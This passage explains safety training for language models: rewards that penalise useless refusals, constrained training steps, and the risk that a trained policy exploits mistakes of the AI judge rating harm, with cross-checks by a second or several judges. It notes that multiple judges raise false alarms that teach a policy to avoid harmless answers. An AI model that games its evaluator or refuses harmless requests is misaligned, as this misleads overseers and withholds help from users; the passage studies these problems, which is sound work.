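OpenAI's product reward counters this by giving useless refusals almost no reward, and both safety and helpfulness improved in the human comparisons. Another remedy is to constrain training. Entesari and Fazlyab's method leaves an ordinary training step unchanged unless it would break the safety limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction needed. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step, and the maths results show that the loss of ability can still be large.

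If the judge rates B's dangerous answers as harmless, B's measured expected harm and CVaR are both zero, and changing α or λ won't correct them. The most dangerous answers may also be the hardest to judge, because recognising a workable recipe for a toxin takes more expertise than recognising an insult.

Researchers partly address this by testing with a judge that wasn't used in training. Liu and colleagues had a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the answers for safety, and the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same. This check can detect when a policy has exploited mistakes specific to the training judge, but not when it has exploited mistakes that both judges share.

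A developer could also use several judges in training and take the highest harm rating. A harmful answer would then go undetected only if every judge missed the danger. But false alarms would add up. If three judges each wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently, together they would flag about three in 10,000, and the policy would learn to avoid more harmless answers.
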